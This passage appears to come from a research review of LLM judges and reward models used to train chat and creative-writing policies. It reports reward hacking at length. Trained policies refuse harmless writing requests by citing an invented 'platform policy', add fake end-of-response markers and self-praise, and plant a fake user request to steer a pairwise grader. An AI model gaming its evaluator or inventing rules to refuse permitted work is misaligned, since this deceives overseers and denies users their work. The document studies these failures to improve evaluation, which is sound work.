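The result of a developer's test can depend on one word in the judge's instructions. All seven judges would have passed a test that asked which story was better, but five of them could not tell a story from scrambled words when asked about creativity. Few policies start out writing scrambled stories, but some of the mathematics policies described earlier learned to submit random characters because their judge accepted them.

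### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

Even within mathematics and science, a model's skill at solving problems does not fully carry over to judging answers. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems and then choose between a right and a wrong answer to each one. On problems they had solved, the models chose the wrong answer 14% to 37% of the time. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 37.3%.

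Much of a judge's difficulty on these tasks comes from lacking the correct answer. When the researchers included it in the instructions, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy as a judge rose from 66.7% to 94.5%. They could not give a judge any comparable information that would settle which of two stories is better.

S2J, short for Solve-to-Judge, trains the judge to use what it knows. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two it was given. It earns 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 for a good answer of its own. On a checkable task, a program decides whether that answer is right. On a subjective task, a separate reward model scores the judge's answer (*s*), the answer people preferred (*s*₊) and the one they rejected (*s*₋). The judge earns the second 0.5 if

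|*s* − *s*₊| < |*s* − *s*₋|, provided that *s*₊ > *s*₋

If the preferred answer scores 8 and the rejected one 4, an answer that scores 7 earns the reward and one that scores 5 does not. The condition on the right excludes pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 21.1% of the problems it could solve, down from 37.3%. The researchers also trained versions on less varied data, which provides the most direct test in this literature of whether judging skill carries over to other tasks.

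| Training data | Choosing right answers over wrong ones | Agreement with human preferences | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 54.7% | 20.9% |
| Mathematics and general knowledge | 63.1% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both, plus human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Training on mathematics alone made the judge better at recognising right answers but lowered its agreement with people by almost six points. Adding questions from other fields, also with known answers, recovered most of that loss. Only training on human preferences raised agreement clearly above its starting level.

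The preference test uses people's votes on general chatbot replies, so the effect on fiction could be larger or smaller. The researchers tested only one base model this way and sampled at most 512 comparisons from any large subset, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, though a fall of almost six points is less likely to be.

Practice at solving seems to help a judge only when it is also learning to give correct verdicts. When the researchers trained the judge on all the data but rewarded only its own answers, it got worse at both kinds of judging (53.4% and 52.5%). Rewarding only its verdicts gave 62.5% and 62.7%, and using both rewards gave the 65.5% and 64.3% in the table.

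Two versions of RM-R1 show a similar trade-off. One starts from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and the other from a model that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before training as judges, these starting models solved 66% and 88% of a set of MATH problems. The DeepSeek-R1 version was slightly better at choosing right answers (64.7% against 62.0%) but much worse at predicting human preferences (53.5% against 65.2%). On the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, it scored 56.8%, compared with 81.8% for the Qwen2.5 version. The starting models may not account for all of the Qwen2.5 version's lead on preferences and writing, because that version also learned from examples by stronger models.

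### The best case for judge transfer

These results count against training a judge on mathematics alone, but K2's critic also learned from preference data. In S2J, the judge trained on all the data, including preference data, was better at both tasks than the judges trained only on checkable data. It is unclear whether early preference data is enough to keep a critic like K2's good at judging writing during a long series of updates on checkable tasks. S2J suggests mixing in preference data throughout and drawing the checkable tasks from many fields.

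WritingPreferenceBench may also underestimate how useful a judge that is good at checkable tasks would be, because its designers removed the mistakes such a judge should be best at finding. A policy's essays will often contain these mistakes, especially early in training, and penalising them can improve the essays even if the judge lacks good taste.

The benefit should shrink as the policy improves. Once most of its essays are free of plain errors, the remaining differences resemble those in WritingPreferenceBench, where many judges do little better than guessing. The judges' scores may then depend mostly on habits such as favouring long texts, which the policy can exploit. A judge could therefore help early in a training run and do harm later, although none of these studies trained a policy to test this.

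### What training on mathematics does for the policy

The evidence for policy transfer is much stronger. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many fields (labeled "Web"), or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier or a frozen reward model trained on human preferences. Qwen2-72B graded answers on the two chat benchmarks.

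| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
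| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier greatly improved the chat scores. Some of this gain may be basic competence at answering requests, since the starting model had no earlier post-training. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model had no reference answers. But the model scored far lower on AlpacaEval after mathematics training than after chat training, at 29.9 compared with 61.2. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, at 35.6 and 63.6.

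Mixing the rewards by scoring the mathematics half with the verifier instead of the reward model raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. Arena-Hard barely changed. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer in size to the verifier's.

When the researchers used the rewards one after the other, the order mattered. Training on mathematics and then chat gave the best MATH500 score of any run with this model. When chat came first, training on mathematics lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2. Ending with Web questions instead left it at 60.4, so the broader checkable tasks did less damage than mathematics, as they also did to the judge in S2J. But on Arena-Hard, the run ending with mathematics scored higher than the one ending with Web questions, at 80.2 and 78.7. The two-stage runs also had twice as much training as the others,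 which may explain some of their gains.

As in RLLM and URPO, no human ratings confirm the language model's grades for chat. When Gemini 3.8 Flash regraded three of the runs, chat training still beat mathematics training on AlpacaEval, but its lead fell from 31 points to 13. Some of the apparent improvement in chat therefore depends on the grader.

Training on mathematics with the reward model hints that a judge's skill can transfer from human preferences to mathematics, the opposite direction from the one Moonshot hopes for. The reward model had learned from human preferences, yet training with it raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 78.8, within a point of the result with the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a reward model may have learned some sense of correctness from its preference data.

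The reward model stayed frozen in every run, so training on mathematics could improve only the policy. That improvement may even create a problem for a developer who relies on a judge. If the policy makes fewer obvious mistakes after this training, the unchanged judge will more often be scoring on style alone, where it is least reliable.

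## Reasoning judges for chat: high scores from fabricated refusals

The tests of taste in the last section used existing texts. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, instead trained policies on ordinary chat requests and tracked how quality changed as the policies adapted to their judges. Chat has no answer key, so they used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, as the gold evaluator. It scored the replies used to train smaller judges, and later graded the policies trained against those judges.

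The design follows Gao and colleagues, except that the gold evaluator writes out its reasoning instead of producing only a number. The team chose an open model for this role partly so they could show its reasoning to the smaller judges. Those judges were Qwen3 models, so the team avoided using a Qwen model as the gold evaluator because its scores might have been biased towards them.

### Turning opinions into a checkable task

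Predicting a chat reply's gold score is a checkable task, even though writing a good reply is not. The score a reply deserves is a matter of opinion, but once gpt-oss-120b has given it a gold score, such as 7 out of 9, a program can compare a smaller judge's guess with that score.

Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 scored replies to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, learned in two stages. They first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores, which is known as distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for matching the scores:

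*r* = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81

Here *ŝ* is the judge's score, *s* is the gold score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. If the gold score is 8 and the judge gives 5, the reward is 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The reward for an unusable score is −1. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish their verdicts properly. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and GRPO cut this to less than 1%.

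A developer can also make judging checkable without a gold evaluator. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write a distorted version of a user's request and then answer it. That answer should suit the original request less well than a direct answer, so the judge earns a reward for preferring the direct one. The training data combined 17,000 chat requests of this kind with 5,000 mathematics problems. Training raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at choosing right answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, but raised its agreement with human votes on chat only from 65.9% to 66.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained about four points on both measures.

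In both methods, the check is only as accurate as the labels. A judge that predicted every one of gpt-oss-120b's scores would also repeat all of its scoring mistakes.

### Non-reasoning judges failed at every size

The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on requests the judges had not seen. During training, both the judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

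The results with the non-reasoning judges resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually received a perfect 9 from their own judge, but their gold scores had dropped sharply by the end of training. Larger judges generally delayed the drop and allowed gold scores to peak higher. Even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the drop, and neither did KL penalties of four strengths in runs with the Llama policy.

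A test before training would have given little warning. The team measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Training had raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's score from 41.73 to 87.82.

### With reasoning judges, the gold score rose too

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to a perfect score from their own judge. This time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

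Reasoning alone was not enough to produce this result. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score still declined, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. A Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned but had not been trained on the gold labels soon gave the policies high scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

In the runs with the larger trained judges, the two scores never diverge, which looks like a success. But the scores suddenly began rising faster, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The researchers read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found the same strategy throughout.

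### An invented rule against writing

One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy gave the following answer instead of an essay.

1. It refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text of any kind, and offered help with other topics.
2. It printed a line marking the end of the response, so that the rest would look like someone else's commentary.
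3. It declared that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives.
4. It set out the invented policy, which prohibited essays, texts of any specified length and even questions about which habits to change.
5. It repeated, several times, that the request broke this policy and that the refusal was right.

gpt-oss-120b gave this answer a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, approved of the refusal and concluded that the answer contained no adversarial content.

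Liu and colleagues had instructed the judge to look for such content. They had seen policies attempt similar tricks in preliminary runs, so they had put markers around each answer and added a rule that any answer crafted to manipulate the judge should score very poorly. After finding the fabricated refusals, they rewrote the instructions to target this pattern and added rules to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over anything in the user's message, but gpt-oss-120b still missed the fabrications.

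The trick may work because refusing is sometimes right, and a judge that sees only the request and the answer cannot check which rules the assistant had to follow. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests and to rank instructions by their source. The second part of this training was only partly successful. In one test, a user's message tries to make the model write "access granted", which the system prompt forbids. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's o4-mini. A model that follows policies but can't reliably tell who issued them would be easily fooled by a made-up policy, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

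Kimi K2's rubric against explaining an answer's merits would penalise the self-praise in this example but might not penalise the invented policy. The model being trained could then drop the praise and keep inventing policies.

### The refusals also won on Arena-Hard

The researchers next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, the benchmark that the Kimi team and the RLLM researchers used to measure creative writing. It takes its requests from a different source than training did and uses a different grader, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. The policy's answers are compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash's for creative writing and with o3-mini's for hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions. The scores below include the benchmark's usual adjustment for style.

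| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy earned its creative-writing score with the same kind of manipulation that had earned it high scores from gpt-oss-120b. It is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned to write better than Gemini 2.5 when a Llama model almost nine times its size scored 36.4%. A developer would normally take the benchmark result as independent confirmation of the gold scores, but here the two evaluators agreed because the manipulation worked on both. Neither the benchmark result nor the rising gold score was therefore a sign of good writing.

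The policy found the trick by optimising against a small Qwen judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b. The trick then worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, two much stronger models that the policy had never trained against. Both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show that it would work on another company's judge. The effect also depended on the policy, as the two Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

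Researchers already knew that such benchmarks could be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a single fixed reply, unrelated to any of the questions, scored 83.0 on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. People designed that reply, whereas here ordinary reinforcement learning produced the manipulation without anyone intending it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the Arena-Hard paper, checked how well the benchmark's rankings matched human preferences, but a good match on ordinary models is weak evidence that it can correctly rank a model that has learned to manipulate its grader.

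This makes some of the earlier evidence harder to interpret. Kimi K2 scored lower on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts than a policy that refused to write. Nothing suggests that K2 also refused, but RLLM's gains on the same prompts would be more convincing if someone had read a sample of the answers.

### A different trick for a judge that compares answers

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that compare answers in pairs. The non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge severely hacked it, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving its score from the gold evaluator. On Arena-Hard, this second policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3. Without the adjustment for style,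 it won 99.2% and 97.2% of its comparisons.

The policy did this by rewriting the question. One user asked for a Python script to take screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The policy supplied a script, followed by dozens of lines announcing the end of the text, the file or the session. Among those lines, it inserted a fake copy of the user's request with new requirements, including two exact headings and the final word "done", and then gave an answer that met them.

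GPT-4.1 mistook the extra requirements for the user's. It praised the policy for meeting them and marked down o3-mini, whose script came with explanations and usage instructions, for using the wrong headings and not ending with "done". This trick is more powerful in a comparison, because the invented requirements can hurt the opponent as well as help the policy. That may help explain why the score on hard prompts was so much higher than with the judge that graded single answers.

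Comparing pairs also made training take about six times as long on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers in a group. The team therefore tried only one policy and one size of judge.

### Similar test scores, different training runs

The researchers changed one part of the judges' training at a time to find out why the reasoning judges produced such high gold scores. The table covers the judges that score single answers.

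| Judge | Agreement with gold | Policies' gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

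The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point. Both wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, but only one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained with the other judge got high scores from their own judge and low scores from the gold evaluator, as did policies trained with the non-reasoning judges.

Giving the judge rubrics tested whether good criteria could replace the distilled reasoning. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of what to look for, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these lists both while learning to judge and while scoring the policy. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before the judge was trained, and slightly afterwards. Policies trained against this judge still hacked it. The distilled reasoning shows how gpt-oss-120b assesses a particular answer, including what it overlooks, while a rubric only describes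 a good answer to the request.

Longer reasoning helped. The team distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from gpt-oss-120b's low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their agreement with the gold evaluator was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34, respectively. Policies hacked the low-effort judge more severely than the medium-effort one, and only those trained with the high-effort judge consistently earned high gold scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone had the same agreement as the medium-effort judge, but the medium-effort judge trained stronger policies, at least from Qwen2.5. Reasoning may not help on every kind of subjective task, since Raychev and colleagues found that judges of creative writing usually trained higher-rated policies when they answered directly.

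These figures are a serious problem for staged validation. If a developer had required an agreement of at least 85, all six judges in the table would have passed, including the four that policies visibly hacked. Raising the requirement to 87 would have excluded the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, which had produced high gold scores, and kept the 14-billion-parameter one, which had not. No threshold separates the four hacked judges from the other two. The test used 738 examples from the same collection as the training data, and a judge can do very well on ordinary replies without ever being tested on one that invents a policy.

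Even a threshold that did separate them would have selected judges that led to fabricated refusals, because the test measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b, which also gave those refusals high scores.

### Better reasoning or shared blind spots

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from supervision of its reasoning as well as its final score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, supports this with an experiment. The team collected the reasons human experts gave for preferring one answer to another, then measured how many of those reasons a judge also gave. When they rewarded a judge only for choosing the right answer, the share of human reasons it gave fell from 25% to 21% on general tasks and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the judge's own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other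 rose from 18% to 62%.

A second judge earned a reward only when it chose correctly, and the reward was larger when its reasons also matched the experts'. During training, the two judges chose correctly about equally often, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline in the first judge's reasoning. Something similar may have happened to the judges that Liu's team trained with GRPO alone. If such a judge stops checking answers and relies on how they look, a policy can earn high scores just by making its answers look right.

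The Qwen team also trained policies with both judges. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the policy trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the other judge scored 62.0%. Liu's results make it hard to know how much of that seven-point gain comes from better writing.

Distillation may have worked for a less encouraging reason. A judge that imitates the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold evaluator, may also learn to make the same scoring mistakes. A policy that learns to exploit those mistakes will then get high scores from both. A judge trained with GRPO alone makes mistakes of its own, so the policy finds tricks that work on the judge but not on gpt-oss-120b, and the two scores diverge. On this account, distillation hid reward hacking from the gold evaluator without reducing it.

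The published results fit both explanations, and both may be partly right. The gold score rose somewhat before its rapid increase, and those earlier gains could reflect better answers. To check, people would have to rate answers from throughout the run. The researchers describe a close reading only of the strategy that the policies eventually adopted.

### Checking the gold evaluator

A rising score from a gold model doesn't prove success by itself, so the developer needs other evidence, of a kind the policy could not have influenced by the same means.

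*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy whose accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, appeared to jump from about 5% to 95% around step 400, as judged by GPT-4o. Only 6.7% of the responses GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to persuade the judge with headings, bullet points and bold type. The same check can't be run on open-ended chat requests, because they have no reference answer.

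Another possibility is to use several evaluators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three leading models from different families. Such a panel would be a good test of whether the fabricated refusals work only on OpenAI's models. It would still miss any trick that works on all three, and the Arena-Hard results already show that changing the grader, prompt and scoring method is not always enough to catch one.

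Some failures on subjective tasks are still easy to count. A program could search for answers that mention a policy or contain text after an end-of-response marker, and a developer could track how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Reading the answers can also reveal tricks that nobody expected, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem. This need not take long, because if a trick appears in 5% of a policy's answers, a random sample of 100 will include at least one example more than 99% of the time. But while anyone would notice a missing essay, a reader could easily overlook a habit that makes each essay slightly worse while raising the judge's score.

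## Creative writing: when the more accurate judge trains the worse writer

In the chat experiment, policies trained with reasoning judges earned the highest gold scores, but they did so by inventing rules against writing. Raychev and colleagues mostly found the opposite in a similar experiment on short stories. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered immediately usually trained the better-rated writers.

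### A gold evaluator trained on Reddit votes

The experiment uses LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to pick the better story, and it then chose correctly in 79% of 1,000 other pairs. The team froze this model's weights and used it as the gold evaluator.

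The gold evaluator next labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its choices. They had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the team trained two judges at each size:

- The *direct judge* outputs only A or B. It learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold evaluator's choices.
- The *reasoning judge* writes an analysis before its verdict. It learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the same choice as the gold evaluator. It had no gold reasoning to imitate, because the gold evaluator also outputs only a letter.

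The reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size, so a developer who chose judges by static accuracy would always have picked it. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with GRPO raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training it to imitate the written reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%.

### Online DPO and Elo ratings

The policies were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They learned through online DPO, which repeats three steps.

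1. The policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. The judge compares the two stories in both orders. If its verdicts contradict each other, the program discards the pair.
3. An update makes the preferred story more probable relative to the other one.

Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO uses new stories from the current policy, so the judge has to assess whatever the policy has most recently learned to write.

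For a preferred story A and a rejected story B, the update reduces the loss −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

Here π is the probability that the policy writes a given story, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model writes it. Δ therefore measures how far the policy has shifted towards A and away from B. A smaller value of the constant β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

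Every ten training steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training and from different runs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one writer's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 85% for a 300-point lead. Only differences between ratings in the same set are meaningful.

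### Seven wins out of eight for the direct judges

The table compares the highest gold rating each policy reached when trained with each of the two kinds of judge. A positive number means the policy reached a higher rating with the direct judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
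| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge won in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. These intervals come from resampling the gold evaluator's comparisons. Each result rests on a single training run per judge, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

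Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of what they had gained. Their gold ratings fell by an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 at step 320 to 1972 at step 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. That fits the definition of reward hacking, though some of the drop may be noise, since the gold rating was still 577 at step 450.

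### Choosing which version of a judge to use

Training a judge produces several saved versions, and developers usually choose the one with the best validation score, as Liu and colleagues did for their reasoning judges. Raychev's team tested that rule by training policies with seven versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before GRPO to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better-rated writer than the 300-step version.

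This comparison shows that a judge can be three points more accurate without training a better writer, even when the two judges are versions of the same model only 50 steps apart. But it is only one comparison from a shorter set of runs, so it doesn't show that developers should stop training their judges early.

The DPO formula suggests how that can happen. If the judge wrongly prefers B, the loss becomes −log σ(−βΔ), and the gradient changes by β∇Δ. The size and direction of that change depend on the two stories. Confusing two nearly identical stories does little harm, but repeatedly preferring stories with a particular flaw teaches the policy to reproduce it. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions. The judge is also validated only on stories by people, though in training it compares only stories by the policy. Raychev and colleagues offer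 this as a possible explanation and did not measure the effect of individual errors.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also supports the idea that some errors matter more than others. It trained language models on general chat prompts with 13 reward models, three times each. Ordinary accuracy predicted the results less well than accuracy measures that accounted for how harmful each error was.

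The surest way to compare judges is to train a policy with each one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use. Short trial runs would cost less but could mislead developers. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. A trial that stopped before the peak would not reveal the decline, so a developer would need to run it for as long as the planned training.

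### Larger judges trained better writers

Judge size mattered at least as much as the answer format. With direct judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily. The policy peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 1451 with the 14-billion one.

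In a formula fitted to the 16 runs in the main comparison, each doubling of a direct judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the corresponding gains are 116 and 119. The formula has six constants fitted to only 16 results, so these numbers would be unreliable as predictions for larger models.

The gains from using a judge larger than the policy it trains are encouraging for developers who can afford one. They also fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger reward model delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

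Keeping the policy close to the reference model did not help in these experiments. In a separate set of runs with a direct judge, loosening this constraint by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from about 380 to more than 1,100. The tighter constraint seems to have prevented some improvements that the gold evaluator would have rewarded.

### One opening line for almost every story

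A policy could earn a high gold rating and still write repetitive stories. When the policy and its direct judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from its best-rated version began with the same line. It also repeated lines more often than the corresponding policy trained with a reasoning judge, although the stories converged in style with both kinds of judge.

Pairwise comparison makes this repetition easy to miss. The judge sees two stories written for one prompt, and if both begin with the same line, the line cannot affect the verdict. The judge also can't see that the policy has used the line for hundreds of other prompts. The gold evaluator has the same limitation because it also compares pairs of stories for a single prompt. A person who might like the opening in one story would notice the problem at once after reading ten.

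Other faults are visible within a single story. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties it added while a policy learned to write fiction. The first, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds profound but makes no sense, as when one character wants to die and another replies that they are already dead. By step 25, another penalized stories that ran well past 2,000 words by adding scenes and epilogues. A judge trained on readers' votes can mistake such faults for depth or ambition.

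### Would another evaluator agree?

Raychev and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish whether writing out the reasoning made the judges worse. They trained the direct judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the two groups differed in both training method and answer format. A reasoning judge trained another way might have done better.

The gold evaluator also has more in common with the direct judges. They all started from Qwen3 models, were trained by supervised fine-tuning, and answer immediately. The team suggests that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on its original model's preferences when stories differ from those in its training data. If the direct judges and the gold evaluator share those preferences, a policy could score well with both without writing better stories. To test this, the team proposes comparing the gold evaluator's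 choices with those of the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. Closer agreement on the later stories would support the explanation.

A small check with another judge gives reason for caution. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, compared the best-rated writers from two of the settings in the table, on 40 prompts each. The writer trained with the direct judge won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Together, that is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%.

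The team fairly calls this result inconclusive on whether the direct judges had any advantage. But it is hard to reconcile with an advantage as large as the gold ratings imply, since leads of 135 and 269 Elo points correspond to about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, or 60 out of 80 in total. Either the gold ratings overstate the difference or Qwen3-235B, which used different criteria, could not detect it. Qwen3-235B also answered without reasoning and was shown each pair in only one order. People never rated the stories, so we don't know which writers they would prefer.

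### Why reasoning judges did better on chat

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because both may show the same weakness in judges whose training rewards only the verdict. Raychev's reasoning judges learned through GRPO alone, without first imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning. Policies also hacked the chat judges that Liu's team trained with GRPO alone.

Neither team tested this inference, but studies of how such training affects a judge's reasons give it some independent support. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict for reasons that don't match a reference explanation. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for its verdicts raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

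They also compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy, at 74.1% and 74.7%. The second gave mismatched reasons far more often (for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, against 40.0%), and the policy trained with it collapsed while the other policy kept improving. Across all the judges, accuracy on this benchmark correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' average performance. Counting only verdicts with matching reasons raised the correlation to 0.95. But they tested few judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

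Rewarding a judge for its reasons may help less with fiction. Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that adding this reward raised the share of human reasons the judge also gave from 25% to 37% on general tasks, but only from 24% to 25% on creative writing. The reward prevented the decline that came with verdict-only training but taught the judge little about what readers value in a story. The training data came from general tasks, so examples from fiction might have helped more.

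The proposed reconciliation also explains only why Raychev's reasoning judges produced poor results, not why the non-reasoning judges produced better ones. In the chat experiment, policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Raychev's runs used a different learning algorithm and fewer steps, so longer training might have produced a similar collapse.

The other explanation for the chat results, that the judges shared the gold evaluator's mistakes, would explain both halves of the pattern. In each experiment, the winning judges worked most like their gold evaluator, which reasons first in Liu's case and answers directly in Raychev's. Researchers could test the two explanations by training both kinds of judge on labels from each kind of gold evaluator, then asking people to rate the resulting stories. If people preferred the same writers whichever gold evaluator was used, shared mistakes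 would be a less likely cause.

### What a more predictive test would contain

Accuracy on a fixed test can still be useful if the test is well designed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the trained policy's performance, and its strength depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building such a test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*.

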